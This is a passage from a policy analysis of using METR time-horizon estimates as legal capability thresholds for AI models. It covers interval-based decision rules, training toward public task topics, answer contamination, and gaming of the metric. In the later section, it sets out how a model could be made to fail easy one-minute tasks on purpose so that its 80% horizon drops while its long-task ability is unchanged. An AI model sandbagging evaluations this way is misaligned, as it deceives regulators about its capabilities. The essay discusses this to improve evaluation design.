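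With an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's, the choice matters much more. The upper-end rule would apply to half of models with a true horizon of 4.4 hours, while the lower-end rule would apply to half only at a true horizon of 58 hours. The best systems would take more than a year to go from 4.4 hours to 58.

The right version depends on what each mistake costs. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, it makes sense to act when:

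chance of being over the threshold > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once there is a 10% chance that a model is over the threshold. Opus 4.6, at 37%, would have been well above that. A rule based on the central estimate suits a regulator who considers the two mistakes about equally bad. If we read the ends of a 95% interval as probabilities, a regulator using the upper end acts at a 2.5% chance, which makes sense if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the lower end makes sense if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss.

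The upper end is a sensible choice if crossing the threshold only leads to a closer inspection, because a false alarm then means some weeks of testing. Nuclear regulators similarly add a margin to an operator's demonstrated time. But 39 to 1 is harder to justify if crossing the threshold stops a release worth billions of dollars.

The upper-end rule also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. With a 16-hour trigger, that change would raise the central estimate at which the rule applies from 3.6 to 7 hours. Under a lower-end rule, developers would benefit from tests that are as uninformative as possible.

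No version of the rule protects against a systematic error in the human times, because the interval doesn't account for one. A regulator who thinks they could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3 has to widen the interval or change the threshold.

### Training towards the test

Once a number has consequences, developers have a reason to influence it. *How to game the METR plot* observes that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

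A few tasks can change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose a system with a two-hour horizon completes 7 of the 14 tasks. After targeted training it completes 10, so its odds of success rise from 1 to 2.5. If the curve depended only on these tasks and had a slope of 1, the horizon would rise to five hours, the equivalent of almost five months of progress. The other tasks in the suite would reduce the effect.

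A commenter on the post replied that the case for exponential progress also draws on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data, not just on 14 tasks. This argument, like Kwa's defence of the method, supports the trend but not a threshold decision about a single model.

Models may also have seen the answers in training. Witkin notes that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection, have public solutions. METR checked for a related problem by removing the roughly 15% of its suite that is publicly available. Most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, mainly because of its high scores on RE-Bench, which METR thinks are legitimate. The check doesn't fully address Witkin's concern, since a solution to the same problem can be online even if the task is private.

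So far companies have mostly wanted long horizons, because they are good publicity. A legal limit would reverse that incentive, and a developer could then lower its model's score by having the model fail a few tasks on purpose. These might not need to be hard tasks, because METR's curve is very sensitive to results on very easy ones. Failures there flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Under a rule based on 80% success, a model that failed some one-minute tasks could appear less capable while still doing the longest tasks as well as before.

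Requiring developers to report horizons at both success rates would make that trick easier to spot. An evaluator could also keep the topics secret and draw different tasks for each model. But every new task needs a human completion time, and for work longer than a day that time has usually been an estimate.
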